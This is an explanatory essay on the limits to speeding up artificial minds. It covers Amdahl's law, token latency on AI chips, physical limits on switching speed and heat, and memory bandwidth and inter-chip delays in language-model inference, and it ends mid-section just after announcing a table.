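# How far artificial minds can be sped up, and which parts of their operation keep a fixed pace

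## What it means for a mind to run faster

The speed of an artificial mind is the amount of thinking an AI system does in a given time, usually measured against a person's. A program's speed depends on the machine running it, so a machine twice as fast finishes the same work in half the time, other things being equal, whereas a person thinks at much the same pace from day to day. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond the human level, lists this among the basic differences between digital and biological intelligence. An operator can speed a digital mind up, slow it down, or pause it for any length of time.

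The usual argument that an AI could think thousands or millions of times faster than the people who built it is based on hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. A year has 8,766 hours, so an AI that ran a thousand times faster than its makers would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. If the work consisted only of thinking, a team could set the AI a problem in the evening and collect a year's work in the morning.

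If AI systems come to do AI research, their speed will affect how quickly an intelligence explosion (a rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems) could happen, and what everyone else could do about it. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the economics and ethics of fast computing, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2018) relates the danger of such a transition to how long people take to make decisions. A slow transition leaves time for considered responses, and an intermediate one leaves time for actions that people have planned beforehand. In a fast one, events move faster than people can make decisions.

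### A ratio between two processes

Speed is relative, and Sandberg remarks that if everything sped up equally, there would be no change. He takes "speeding up" to mean either that more events of one kind happen relative to events of another kind, or that an event now comes before something it used to follow. An airbag controller illustrates the second meaning. It has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, and a controller that took a second would be useless however accurate its decisions were.

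A speed-up factor is the wall-clock time a task takes in a stated comparison case, divided by the time it takes the system being measured. Wall-clock time is ordinary elapsed time, as opposed to the number of steps a machine takes. The factor depends on the task as well as the mind, so one system can have several. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in multiple books in seconds. Compared with a person who needs ten hours for a book, that is a factor of 10,000 or more. The same models write much more slowly than they read, so the reading factor is a poor guide to how fast they can work out something new.

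### Faster, more numerous, or better

The standard term for a very fast mind is "speed superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". He uses "much" to mean several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) repeats his definition alongside his two other forms of superintelligence.

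*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's estimates of what a sped-up emulation could do. At 10,000 times human speed, it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours multiplied by a million is about 913 years). The outside world seems to slow down accordingly. In Bostrom's example, a friend drops a teacup, and the 10,000-fold mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours. That is somewhat too long, because a fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes to such a mind. Reading and writing are also convenient examples because they are nearly all thought. A thesis in marine biology would take longer, since it would also require observing fish, which would still behave at their normal pace.

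Bostrom's definition changes only a mind's speed. Discussions of "faster AI" often mix that change with two others. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, written in 2014 to accompany his book, separate the three with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Serial speed is the rate at which a single chain of dependent steps advances, and throughput is the total work done per second across all the chains running side by side. Copying a program onto more machines raises throughput but not serial speed. The two are interchangeable for some tasks but have very different effects on others. In an example from the notes, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would.

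A mind that runs a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand ordinary minds by taking their jobs in turn, but a thousand ordinary minds can match the fast one only when the job splits into parts, and even then they have to spend time communicating. The one exception the notes consider is that a group brings varied knowledge and approaches, but they discount it because a single fast system could vary its approach from one attempt to the next. Genewein and colleagues list copying as a separate advantage, but they group deeper sequential computation and broader parallel computation under "internal processing speed". That grouping is reasonable in a list of what more computing power makes possible, but the two need to be considered separately when estimating how soon an answer arrives.

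Better thinking per step can also produce an answer sooner, without any step happening faster. Sandberg gives the example of the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies. The number of operations grows with the square of the signal's length N in the older method, but only as N log N in the newer one. For a million samples, this reduces the count from roughly a trillion operations to twenty million. In a 2009 text for the website Edge, Bostrom listed processing speed, better architectures and learning algorithms, and easy copying as separate advantages of machines. He thought the better algorithms were harder to predict and might matter more than raw speed.

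### Tokens, forward passes and latency

A language model produces text in a chain of steps, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that is often only part of a word. For example, "unhelpfulness" may break into "un", "help", "ful" and "ness". To get each token, the computer runs the text so far through all the layers of the neural network, which is called a forward pass. Given "The capital of France is", a pass might yield "Paris". The program appends that word and runs another pass, which might yield the full stop.

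In ordinary decoding, a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, and each pass can begin only after the previous one ends. Suppose a service produces 50 tokens a second in each answer and serves 200 customers at once. Its serial speed is 50 tokens a second, its throughput is 10,000 tokens a second, and each customer waits ten seconds for a 500-token answer. If the company doubles its number of chips, it can serve 200 more customers at once, which doubles throughput but still leaves each customer waiting ten seconds.

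Those ten seconds are a latency, the delay between starting an operation and having its result. Adding capacity doesn't necessarily reduce latency. A second car ferry on a route, for example, doubles the number of cars that cross in a day but doesn't shorten any crossing. Latencies outside the mind matter more the faster the mind runs. For a mind sped up a thousandfold, a one-second pause lasts almost 17 minutes of thinking time. Some of these pauses can't be shortened much. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, and although the amount of data a connection can carry keeps growing, Sandberg judges that communication has essentially reached its speed limit.

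### The critical path

How far extra processors can shorten a task depends on which of its steps need the results of other steps. The task's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

Sandberg's example is adding a list of numbers. One processor adding eight numbers performs seven additions in a row. Four processors can add the numbers in pairs at the same time, leaving four partial sums. Two of them then add those in pairs, and one performs the last addition. The work is still seven additions, but the critical path is only three additions long. The gain grows with the length of the list. A million numbers need 999,999 additions in a row on one processor, but only 20 rounds on half a million processors.

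Other calculations have to be done in order. To follow three bodies moving under one another's gravity, a computer works out their positions at each moment from their positions the moment before, so it cannot start the thousandth step until it has finished the 999th. If T is the total number of steps and C is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, then more processors save time when C grows more slowly than T but hardly help when C is close to T. Even with unlimited processors, the calculation takes at least as long as C steps done in sequence. Going faster than that requires quicker steps or another method with a shorter critical path. Sandberg warns against underrating the second option. People often avoid a limit that holds for a problem in general by reformulating the problem, approximating its answer, or using some regularity in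 the cases they care about.

### Amdahl's law

Few tasks consist of thinking alone. Suppose a person takes 100 hours to finish a project, spending 90 thinking and 10 waiting for deliveries, test results and replies. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in 5.4 minutes but still wait 10 hours, so it would finish in about 10 hours and 5 minutes, 9.9 times faster than the person. A mind a million times faster would do the thinking in about a third of a second, and the project would still take 10 hours.

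The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a task goes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the task that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
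| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

The bottom row shows that a short delay can greatly reduce a large speed-up. A tenth of one per cent of a year is just under nine hours, about as long as a mind running a thousand times faster needs to do a year's thinking. If a year-long project includes that much unavoidable delay, the delay roughly doubles the total time and cuts the speed-up from a thousand to about five hundred.

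The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM. Amdahl (1967) was answering people who expected the next great advances in computing to come from linking many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs went on data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so parallel processing could give at most five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equation. The formula came later and applies to more than parallel machines. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state it for any improvement to any fraction of a computation, and add the corollary that the parts a designer ignores also limit the speed-up. In the 100-hour project, waiting takes up a tenth of the time at first and 99 per cent once the thinking is fast.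 Halving the wait then saves far more time than making thought another thousand times faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size, but Gustafson (1988) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that in practice it almost never does. According to the law, a serial share of 1 per cent should limit the speed-up on a machine with 1,024 processors to a factor of 91, but Gustafson reported a speed-up of 1,016 on a simulation of unstable fluid flow. He explained that people who get a more powerful machine give it a bigger problem, so the parallel part of the work grows while the serial part stays about the same.

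A faster mind can also use its speed to do more thinking in the same time. Suppose a project takes a person 90 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster could spend the same 100 hours and fit 90,000 hours' worth of human thinking into the 90 when it isn't waiting. Gustafson's law measures how much more gets done in a fixed time, which here is about 900 times as much. Amdahl's law measures how much faster a fixed task can be finished, which for the original project is 9.9 times. The 900-fold figure overstates the benefit, though, if the extra 89,910 hours of thought add little that the first 90 missed.

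### Where the delays come from

The writer Kevin Kelly argues, as summarised in the notes *Superintelligence 6*, that faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress is soon limited by slower processes. Whether he is right depends on which processes those are and how much each can be shortened.

Some of the delay is physical, because a switch takes time to change state and a signal takes time to cross a chip. A language model needs a great many such operations for every token. Reasoning adds more delay wherever one thought depends on the last, because extra chips cannot shorten that chain. Certain hardware and programs also have a built-in pace. For example, some brain-like chips are designed to run in real time, at the same pace as the outside process they deal with. Outside the machine, tools take time to run, people take time to reply, and experiments take as long as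 the chemistry or biology takes. A more capable successor also needs a training run, the long sequence of update steps that sets a model's weights, before it can think at all.

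## How fast hardware can switch, and why that is not the speed of thought

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern processor chip has billions of them. A clock on the chip keeps them in step with a regular signal. On the chips that run language models, it ticks about a billion times a second (1 gigahertz, or GHz), so each tick lasts about a nanosecond. Neurons signal to one another in brief electrical pulses called spikes. A fast neuron produces a hundred spikes a second, so by this measure the chip is about ten million times faster.

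That division assumes that one tick does the work of one spike. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* more cautiously assumes that a chip needs a thousand switchings in sequence to reproduce what a spike passes on. The chip would still do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's hundred. At that rate, a mind would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

The thousand is the number of steps that happen in sequence, regardless of how many transistors are involved. In the supplement's account, hundreds of transistors record how strongly a neuron is firing, and they change state a thousand times as the pulse travels, with each change depending on the one before. A neuron has a thousand or more inputs, so a spike may represent much more arithmetic than this. But if circuits can process those inputs in parallel, the extra arithmetic takes more silicon and hardly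 any more time.

The estimate covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many sequential steps that computation needs, although according to the supplement, well over a thousand would be surprising. The hardware's speed advantage shrinks in proportion to the number of steps. If reproducing a spike took a million sequential steps, a 1 GHz chip would be only ten times faster than the neuron.

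### From clock ticks to tokens

No useful computation on a chip finishes in one clock tick, as Erdil (2024) pointed out in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He worked out how long a language model takes per token on an A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020 for AI work. The table gives his figures, converted into ticks of the chip's 1.41 GHz clock.

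| Operation on an A100 | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the nearest on-chip memory | about 21 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Reading from the next nearest | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Any matrix multiplication, however small | about 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy | about 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
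| One token (200 multiplications in sequence) | about 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Even a tiny multiplication takes an A100 chip about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip has to start the right program and fetch the numbers from memory. A multiplication that uses most of the chip's capacity takes at least 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications per layer that must run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, these 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second in one answer.

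Operators accept 100 microseconds per multiplication instead of 4.5 because it makes fuller use of the chip. If they left most of the chip idle, they could in principle run 200 very small multiplications in 0.9 milliseconds, which would produce about 1,100 tokens a second. The matrices of a large model are too big for one chip to handle that way, as the next section explains, but specialised hardware has already passed Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how far response times could fall, cites 1,500 tokens a second for a Llama model with 70 billion weights on Cerebras chips. Erdil's figure therefore describes how operators ran ordinary AI chips in early 2024.

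Erdil also argued that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He assumed that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly as many as an H100, the successor to the A100. A leading model needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations for each forward pass, so the brain's capacity would be enough to generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. For this reason, he preferred to compare minds by total computation.

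This argument is about throughput and doesn't apply to serial speed. If each step in the brain takes a millisecond, two hundred steps in sequence take a fifth of a second. A brain-like machine running Erdil's model could therefore produce at most five tokens a second in one answer, however many answers it worked on at once.

### Circuits built for a single model

An engineer who works on chips for running AI models commented on Erdil's post that general-purpose hardware makes the comparison unfair. In the brain, every connection has its own wiring, so all the connections can work at once. An H100 has a limited number of multiplying circuits and must pass the model's numbers through them in batches. The engineer calculated from the chip's advertised speed that it has about 564,000 of these circuits. Giving each weight in a 175-billion-weight model its own circuit would need about 310,000 times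 as much silicon.

In exchange, each layer would take only a few ticks. The engineer put the brain's rate at about a thousand steps a second (1 kilohertz, or kHz) and concluded that the dedicated machine could run one to two million times faster. That estimate is probably too high on the engineer's assumptions. At about ten ticks per layer, the figure given in a later comment, the H100's clock rate of 1.755 GHz yields 175 million layers a second, or 175,000 times the brain's rate. A millionfold speed-up would need a 10 GHz clock at the same number of ticks per layer.

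Erdil answered that such a machine would be too large for its clock speed. He considered 10¹⁵ multiplying circuits, about equal to a high estimate of the number of connections in a human brain. If the area grew in proportion to the number of circuits, they would cover roughly two square kilometres. Light needs about three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock signal shared by the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's rate.

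The engineer replied that nobody would build this as one chip. About 10,000 chips joined by optical links could each keep a fast clock, and a cluster of neighbouring chips would compute each layer. Someone objected in a further comment that this maklittle difference to the time per token, since the signals still have to travel between the chips.

Part of the disagreement comes from the two machines' sizes. The engineer's 175-billion-weight model would cover about 310 square metres, a square less than 18 metres across. If its signals crossed the whole square at every layer, light delay alone would limit it to about 17,000 times the brain's rate. If each of 100 layers had its own patch of silicon and passed its results to the patch beside it, the limit would be about 170,000 times. The same arrangement for Erdil's machine gives patches 140 metres across and a limit of about 2,000 times. Light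 delay therefore removes much of the millionfold advantage, especially for a larger mind. All these machines would still be far faster than an A100 producing a token every 20 milliseconds.

The mathematics of a neural network is no obstacle either. According to another comment, multiplying two matrices of width N takes only about log N steps in sequence. With enough circuits, a machine can do all the multiplications at once and then add the results in pairs, as Sandberg's processors do with a list of numbers. For matrices 10,000 wide, this takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition.

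Cost is a much greater obstacle. The dedicated machine needs as much silicon as 310,000 H100s to run one copy of one model. While it writes a single answer, only one of its 100 layers is active at any moment. The engineer thought nobody would build it, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more for the same silicon and electricity.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists several cheaper ways to get part of the speedup, including smaller models trained to imitate large ones, weights built permanently into the circuits, and higher clock speeds with stronger cooling. One programming task took the Cerebras system 1.5 seconds, and the essay's guess is that all the improvements together might reduce that to about 10 milliseconds. Nobody has combined them, and several would probably make the model's answers worse.

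Erdil's calculation shows that the ratio of clock speeds is a poor guide to the speed of an existing system. The ratio was ten million when, by his estimate, a language model wrote about 20 times as fast as a person types. The figure of 10,000 in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is a better guide to what someone could build out of transistors, which is how the supplement mostly presents it. The supplement also claims that the hardware of 2025 would be enough, but this is true only of the transistors themselves, because nobody could buy chips that arranged them in the way required. Neither side knows the length of the longest chain of steps in a human-quality thought, which would settle the matter.

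### The limits that physics sets

Transistors are still well short of the fastest switching that physics allows. In any computing step, some physical system changes from one state to another, and the new state has to be distinct enough for a measurement to tell the two apart with certainty. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for such a change. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that it is

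t = h / 4E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Doubling the energy halves the minimum time.

Margolus and Levitin's proof starts from the fact that a quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is a sum of these oscillations, and the two states are fully distinct when the overlap is zero. The proof uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0. Applying it to each oscillation and adding the results shows that the overlap can't reach zero until 4Et/h is at least 1.

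An older limit had the same form but used the spread of the system's energy instead of the average. Under that limit alone, a system with little energy could change arbitrarily fast if the spread were wide enough, but the new proof ruled this out. *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009) combined the two limits and showed that certain states reach the combined limit exactly when the average energy and the energy spread are equal.

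A system can switch back and forth between two states at a rate of 4E/h, but Margolus and Levitin found that it can run through a long series of different states only half as fast. One extra joule, about enough energy to lift an apple one metre, can therefore add at most 3 × 10³³ operations a second to a computer's speed.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass were available as energy (E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The limit applies to total throughput, however the machine is arranged, so a designer can trade some parallel work for serial speed. Spreading the energy over twice as many circuits makes each one half as fast, and concentrating it in fewer circuits makes each one faster.

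Nobody is likely to build this computer, because its matter would have to turn into energy. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, he estimates a limit of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each bit, or 10⁴⁰ per second in total.

Sandberg gives the same rate of 10¹⁵ a second as the limit for computing with molecules, because faster changes take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand. Margolus and Levitin's formula gives a similar limit, since a step lasting 10⁻¹⁵ seconds needs at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and a typical chemical bond breaks at a few times that energy. The limit is a trillion times the brain's 1 kHz. Sandberg says current computers are about 100,000 times slower than the limit, although laboratory devices can already switch in around a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds).

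### Heat

A computer has to get rid of its heat, and this becomes a problem long before its atoms come apart. In principle, computing doesn't have to produce heat if every step is reversible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the result. But erasing a bit produces at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and a computer has to erase bits to correct its errors. Lloyd calculated that his one-kilogram machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. He concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit.

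The same problem arises with ordinary matter. Suppose a kilogram of it performed 10⁴⁰ operations a second and erased only one bit per ten billion operations. It would still give off about 3 gigawatts of heat, as much power as three large power stations produce.

Present-day chips are far less efficient than this and already run close to the limit of their cooling. One comment under Erdil's post argues from their heat output that digital minds could be very fast. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, assuming its working part is a millimetre thick, while a brain gives off about 0.01. Designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster, so a machine that could run the brain's computation in silicon would have plenty of room to speed it up.

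The ratio between those two figures is 100,000, but the chip's lower energy efficiency would offset part of it. Erdil estimates that an H100 uses 700 watts to do the same amount of arithmetic as a brain does on 20 watts, which is 35 times as much power. Dividing by 35 leaves a factor of about 3,000. This figure is rough, because the estimate of the brain's arithmetic could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

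### Why a fast machine has to be small

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If two parts of a machine have to exchange signals within a single step, they can't be further apart than light travels in that time.

A neuron with a rate of 1 kHz has a step of one millisecond, so a machine that runs a million times faster has a step of one nanosecond. If each part of the machine has to receive a signal from every other part within one step, the machine can be at most 30 centimetres wide. If each part also has to send a reply within the same step, the maximum width falls to 15 centimetres. Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces these widths to 21 and 10.5 centimetres.

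| Speed-up over 1 kHz | Length of one step | Greatest width, one-way signal | Greatest width, signal and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 150 m |
| 10,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 30 m | 15 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm | 15 cm |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 picosecond | 0.3 mm | 0.15 mm |

A cube 30 centimetres wide, built from 300 layers each a millimetre thick, could hold about 27,000 chips the size of an H100, with about 90 in each layer. At 564,000 multiplying circuits per chip, it would have about 15 billion circuits, less than a tenth of what the engineer's 175-billion-weight model needs. At 700 watts per chip, it would also give off 19 megawatts of heat, enough to bring its own volume of cold water to the boil in half a second. A machine of this kind would need much smaller and more efficient circuits than an H100 has.

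Signal delays also limit the brain. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, or 10 centimetres a millisecond, which is somewhat less than the brain's width. Signals in wires and optical fibres travel about two million times faster. A machine the size of a brain could therefore run about two million times faster than the brain before signal delays limited it more than they limit the brain.

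The restriction applies only to parts that need each other's results at every step. A larger machine can still do more work in total if its parts can run for a while without exchanging results. Lloyd measures how parallel a computer is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time one bit takes to flip. In his one-litre machine, the crossing takes about ten billion times as long as the flip, so nearly all the work has to be done in parallel. Compressing the machine makes it more serial, and when the whole kilogram has collapsed into a black hole, the two times are about equal.

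The delays would be very noticeable to a mind spread over several sites. If two data centres are 1,000 kilometres apart, a message and its reply take almost 10 milliseconds in optical fibre. For a mind running a million times faster than a person, that is more than two and a half hours of thinking time, so the two sites would work more like colleagues who exchange letters than like the halves of one brain.

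### Comparing tokens with human reading, typing and reactions

Since clock speed is a poor measure, people often compare a model's output with human speech or writing. The conversion depends on how many words a token stands for. In the discussion under his post, Erdil assumed that 50 tokens a second is about 20 words a second and that a fast typist manages about one word a second, which makes the model about 20 times as fast as the typist. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so the model writes about five times as fast as a person reads.

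Other comparisons give different factors. One commenter converted 50 tokens a second into five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, and estimated that this is more than 100 times what an average programmer writes. The commenter added that, in early 2024, most of what models could produce at that speed was routine code.

Reaction time is harder to compare. A person takes about 300 milliseconds to respond to an event, and Erdil's model produces a token in 20 milliseconds, so the model is 15 times faster if it can express its decision in one token. If it first writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it takes six seconds, which is 20 times as long as the person takes. People also make decisions at very different speeds, and reaction time covers only the fastest. *Ultra Instinct (2025)* contrasts choosing which projects to pursue at work, deciding what to have for lunch, and swerving to avoid a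 car accident.

The number of tokens per second also doesn't measure how much thinking each token contains. A program that picks tokens at random can produce them extremely quickly. Erdil observed that GPT-4 took longer over each token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any difficult task, because its tokens were better. He also pointed out that a computer can multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. Judging speed of thought by multiplication would rank a pocket calculator above GPT-4.

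The same thought can also take very different numbers of tokens. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* says the reasoning that models write out before answering is highly wasteful. It suggests that developers could shorten this reasoning with terser phrasing and larger vocabularies, or train models to do it in a few forward passes without writing it down. If a developer cut a model's reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 100 and the answers stayed equally good, the model would reach its conclusion in a tenth of the time while still producing the same number of tokens per second.

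A speed-up factor measured on a whole task is fairer, as long as the person and the model both do it to the same standard. Another comment argues that if one of them can't do the task at all, it is neither faster nor slower than the other. In 1997, chess programs on home computers needed far more time per move to play as well as the best human players, so they were slower than those players, even though their processors ran at millions of cycles a second. The same comment estimated that the language models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people at the tasks both could do.

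## What sets the time a language model needs for one token

When a language model writes a token, most of the time goes to moving numbers, first from memory to the circuits that multiply them and then from one chip to another. The multiplication takes very little time, so the model's speed depends mainly on how fast its memory and the links between its chips can move data.

### From one token to the next

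Suppose someone sends a question to a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. The program already has all the question's tokens, so it first runs them through the network together, in a phase called prefill. According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, because the chip can read each weight once and use it on every token of the question. Models therefore process the tokens of a question much faster than they generate new ones.

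The model generates its answer in a second phase, called decoding, one token at a time. The latest token enters the first layer as a list of about 8,000 numbers, and the layer then performs four matrix multiplications in order. The first produces a query, a key and a value, which are three more lists of numbers. The network compares the query with the keys of all the earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, and mixes their values accordingly. The second multiplication prepares this mixture for the rest of the layer. The third expands the list to several times its length, and the fourth shrinks it again. The next layer can't begin until it has the result.

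After 80 layers and 320 multiplications, a final step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. It also stores the new token's keys and values in the key-value cache. The chip then doesn't have to recompute them, but it has to read the whole cache for each new token.

### The time it takes to read the weights

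At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes. That is far too much to store beside the multiplying circuits, so the weights sit in separate memory chips in the same package, and the processor has to read all of them for every token. This gives the simplest limit on speed:

time per token ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading 140 gigabytes takes 42 milliseconds, and the model can write at most 24 tokens a second. (A single H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so the model needs two, which together can reach 47 tokens a second.) Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 140 billion operations. An H100 can do those in about 0.14 milliseconds, so its multiplying circuits would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

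Operators use the chip's idle time to generate answers for other customers. Once the chip has read a weight, it can apply it to many answers, and the answers that share one reading are called a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading. For an H100 with two-byte weights, it is about 300 answers. Adding customers makes everyone wait longer only when the batch exceeds that size. A full batch raises total throughput from 24 tokens a second to about 7,000, but each customer still gets 24.

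The key-value cache makes this less favourable, because customers share the weights but each has a separate cache. For a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens of text and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. A 128,000-token conversation therefore adds about 30 per cent to what the chips must read for each token, so the model slows down as the text gets longer. With 32 such conversations in a batch, the caches total almost ten times the size of the weights.

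Better memory hasn't shortened the time per token as much as its bandwidth would suggest. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a rule from the chip designer Reiner Pope. An operator gets the most from a server by filling its memory with weights and caches and reading all of it once per token. Each step then takes a time equal to the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. For Nvidia's Rubin generation, this is about 15 milliseconds (288 gigabytes at 20 terabytes a second). The figure has stayed near 20 milliseconds through many generations because capacity and bandwidth have grown together. An operator who keeps filling the memory can serve larger models or more customers with each new chip, but each answer still arrives at around 50 to 70 tokens a second.

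Storing each weight in fewer bits reduces the amount of data the chip has to read. Going from 16 bits to four should make reading the weights four times faster, but the software doesn't always achieve this. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested several methods on an L4, one of Nvidia's smaller chips. A step took 62 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, 59 with one common 4-bit method and 45 with another. Only a method with code tuned to that chip's design came close to the expected gain, at 17 milliseconds.

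A mixture-of-experts model also reduces the number of weights that must be read. Parts of each layer consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Generating a single answer therefore requires only a fraction of the weights for each token, but this fraction grows in a large batch because different tokens use different experts. Erdil calculates that if each token uses one in s of the experts, chosen evenly and independently, a batch of b tokens uses a share of the experts equal to 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b. If each token uses one expert in 16, a batch of 16 tokens needs 64 per cent of the experts, and a batch of 64 needs 98 per cent.

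### Splitting each multiplication across chips

Dividing each layer's matrices among several chips can shorten the time for one token, because the chips read their parts of the matrices at the same time. Giving each chip a few complete layers would not save time, because the chips would have to process the token one after another.

One A100 needs about 25 microseconds to multiply a batch of 256 tokens by a matrix 4,096 numbers wide. If four A100s each take a quarter of the matrix, each chip reads a quarter of the weights and does a quarter of the arithmetic, so they finish in about 6 microseconds.

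In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published an analysis of how far this can go. Suppose each chip holds a square block of the matrix, just large enough to keep its circuits busy. If the side of the block and the batch both become k times smaller, the chip's arithmetic falls by a factor of k³, since it depends on both sides of the block and on the batch. The data it moves falls only by a factor of k², so data movement now limits the speed. The multiplication finishes k² times sooner, and the circuits are busy for only 1/k of the time. With k = 2, the hardware is used half as much and the model runs four times faster, but handling the original batch takes eight times as many chips.

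Steinhardt applied this to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from DeepMind, running on a cluster of A100s. In theory each multiplication would take one or two microseconds. He raised this to four or five to allow for imperfect use of the chips and network delays. He counted two multiplications in sequence per layer, or 160 in all, which gave about 0.7 milliseconds for a forward pass. That would be about 1,400 tokens a second, and accepting lower utilisation would make the model faster.

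Steinhardt recognised that delays between chips would eventually end these gains, but he left them out of the k² rule. Erdil starts by asking why companies serve models so much more slowly if an operator can quadruple a model's speed by halving utilisation.

### Why adding chips eventually slows the model down

When chips share a matrix multiplication, each one holds only part of the matrix, so it can compute only part of each sum. The chips then add up their partial sums and give every chip the total, an operation called an all-reduce. None of them can start the next multiplication until the all-reduce finishes.

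Erdil's simple model arranges the chips in rings. The partial sums travel around the ring, and each chip adds its own share before passing them on. For a ring of R chips, this takes R − 1 hops from one chip to the next, and another R − 1 to hand out the totals. If N chips divide each matrix evenly in both directions, they form a square grid, and each all-reduce involves only one row or column of √N chips. It therefore takes 2(√N − 1) hops. The full formula is

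time per token = L × r × t × 2(√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of all-reduces per layer, t the time for one hop, W the size of the weights in bytes and B the bandwidth of one chip's memory. The first term is the time the chips spend exchanging results, and it grows with the number of chips. The second is the time they spend reading weights, which shrinks.

Somewhere between one chip and infinitely many, the total is smallest. To find that point, write a for L × r × t and M for W/B, the time one chip would need to read all the weights. The total is then 2a(√N − 1) + M/N. Its slope is a/√N − M/N², which is zero when

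N = (M/a)^(2/3)

Putting this back into the formula gives the shortest possible time:

shortest time per token = 3 × a^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2a

For the 70-billion-weight model, M is 42.4 milliseconds. With 80 layers, four all-reduces per layer and one microsecond per hop, a is 0.32 milliseconds. The best number of chips is about 26, which produce a token in 4.3 milliseconds, or 235 tokens a second. The table gives the same formula's results for other numbers of H100s.

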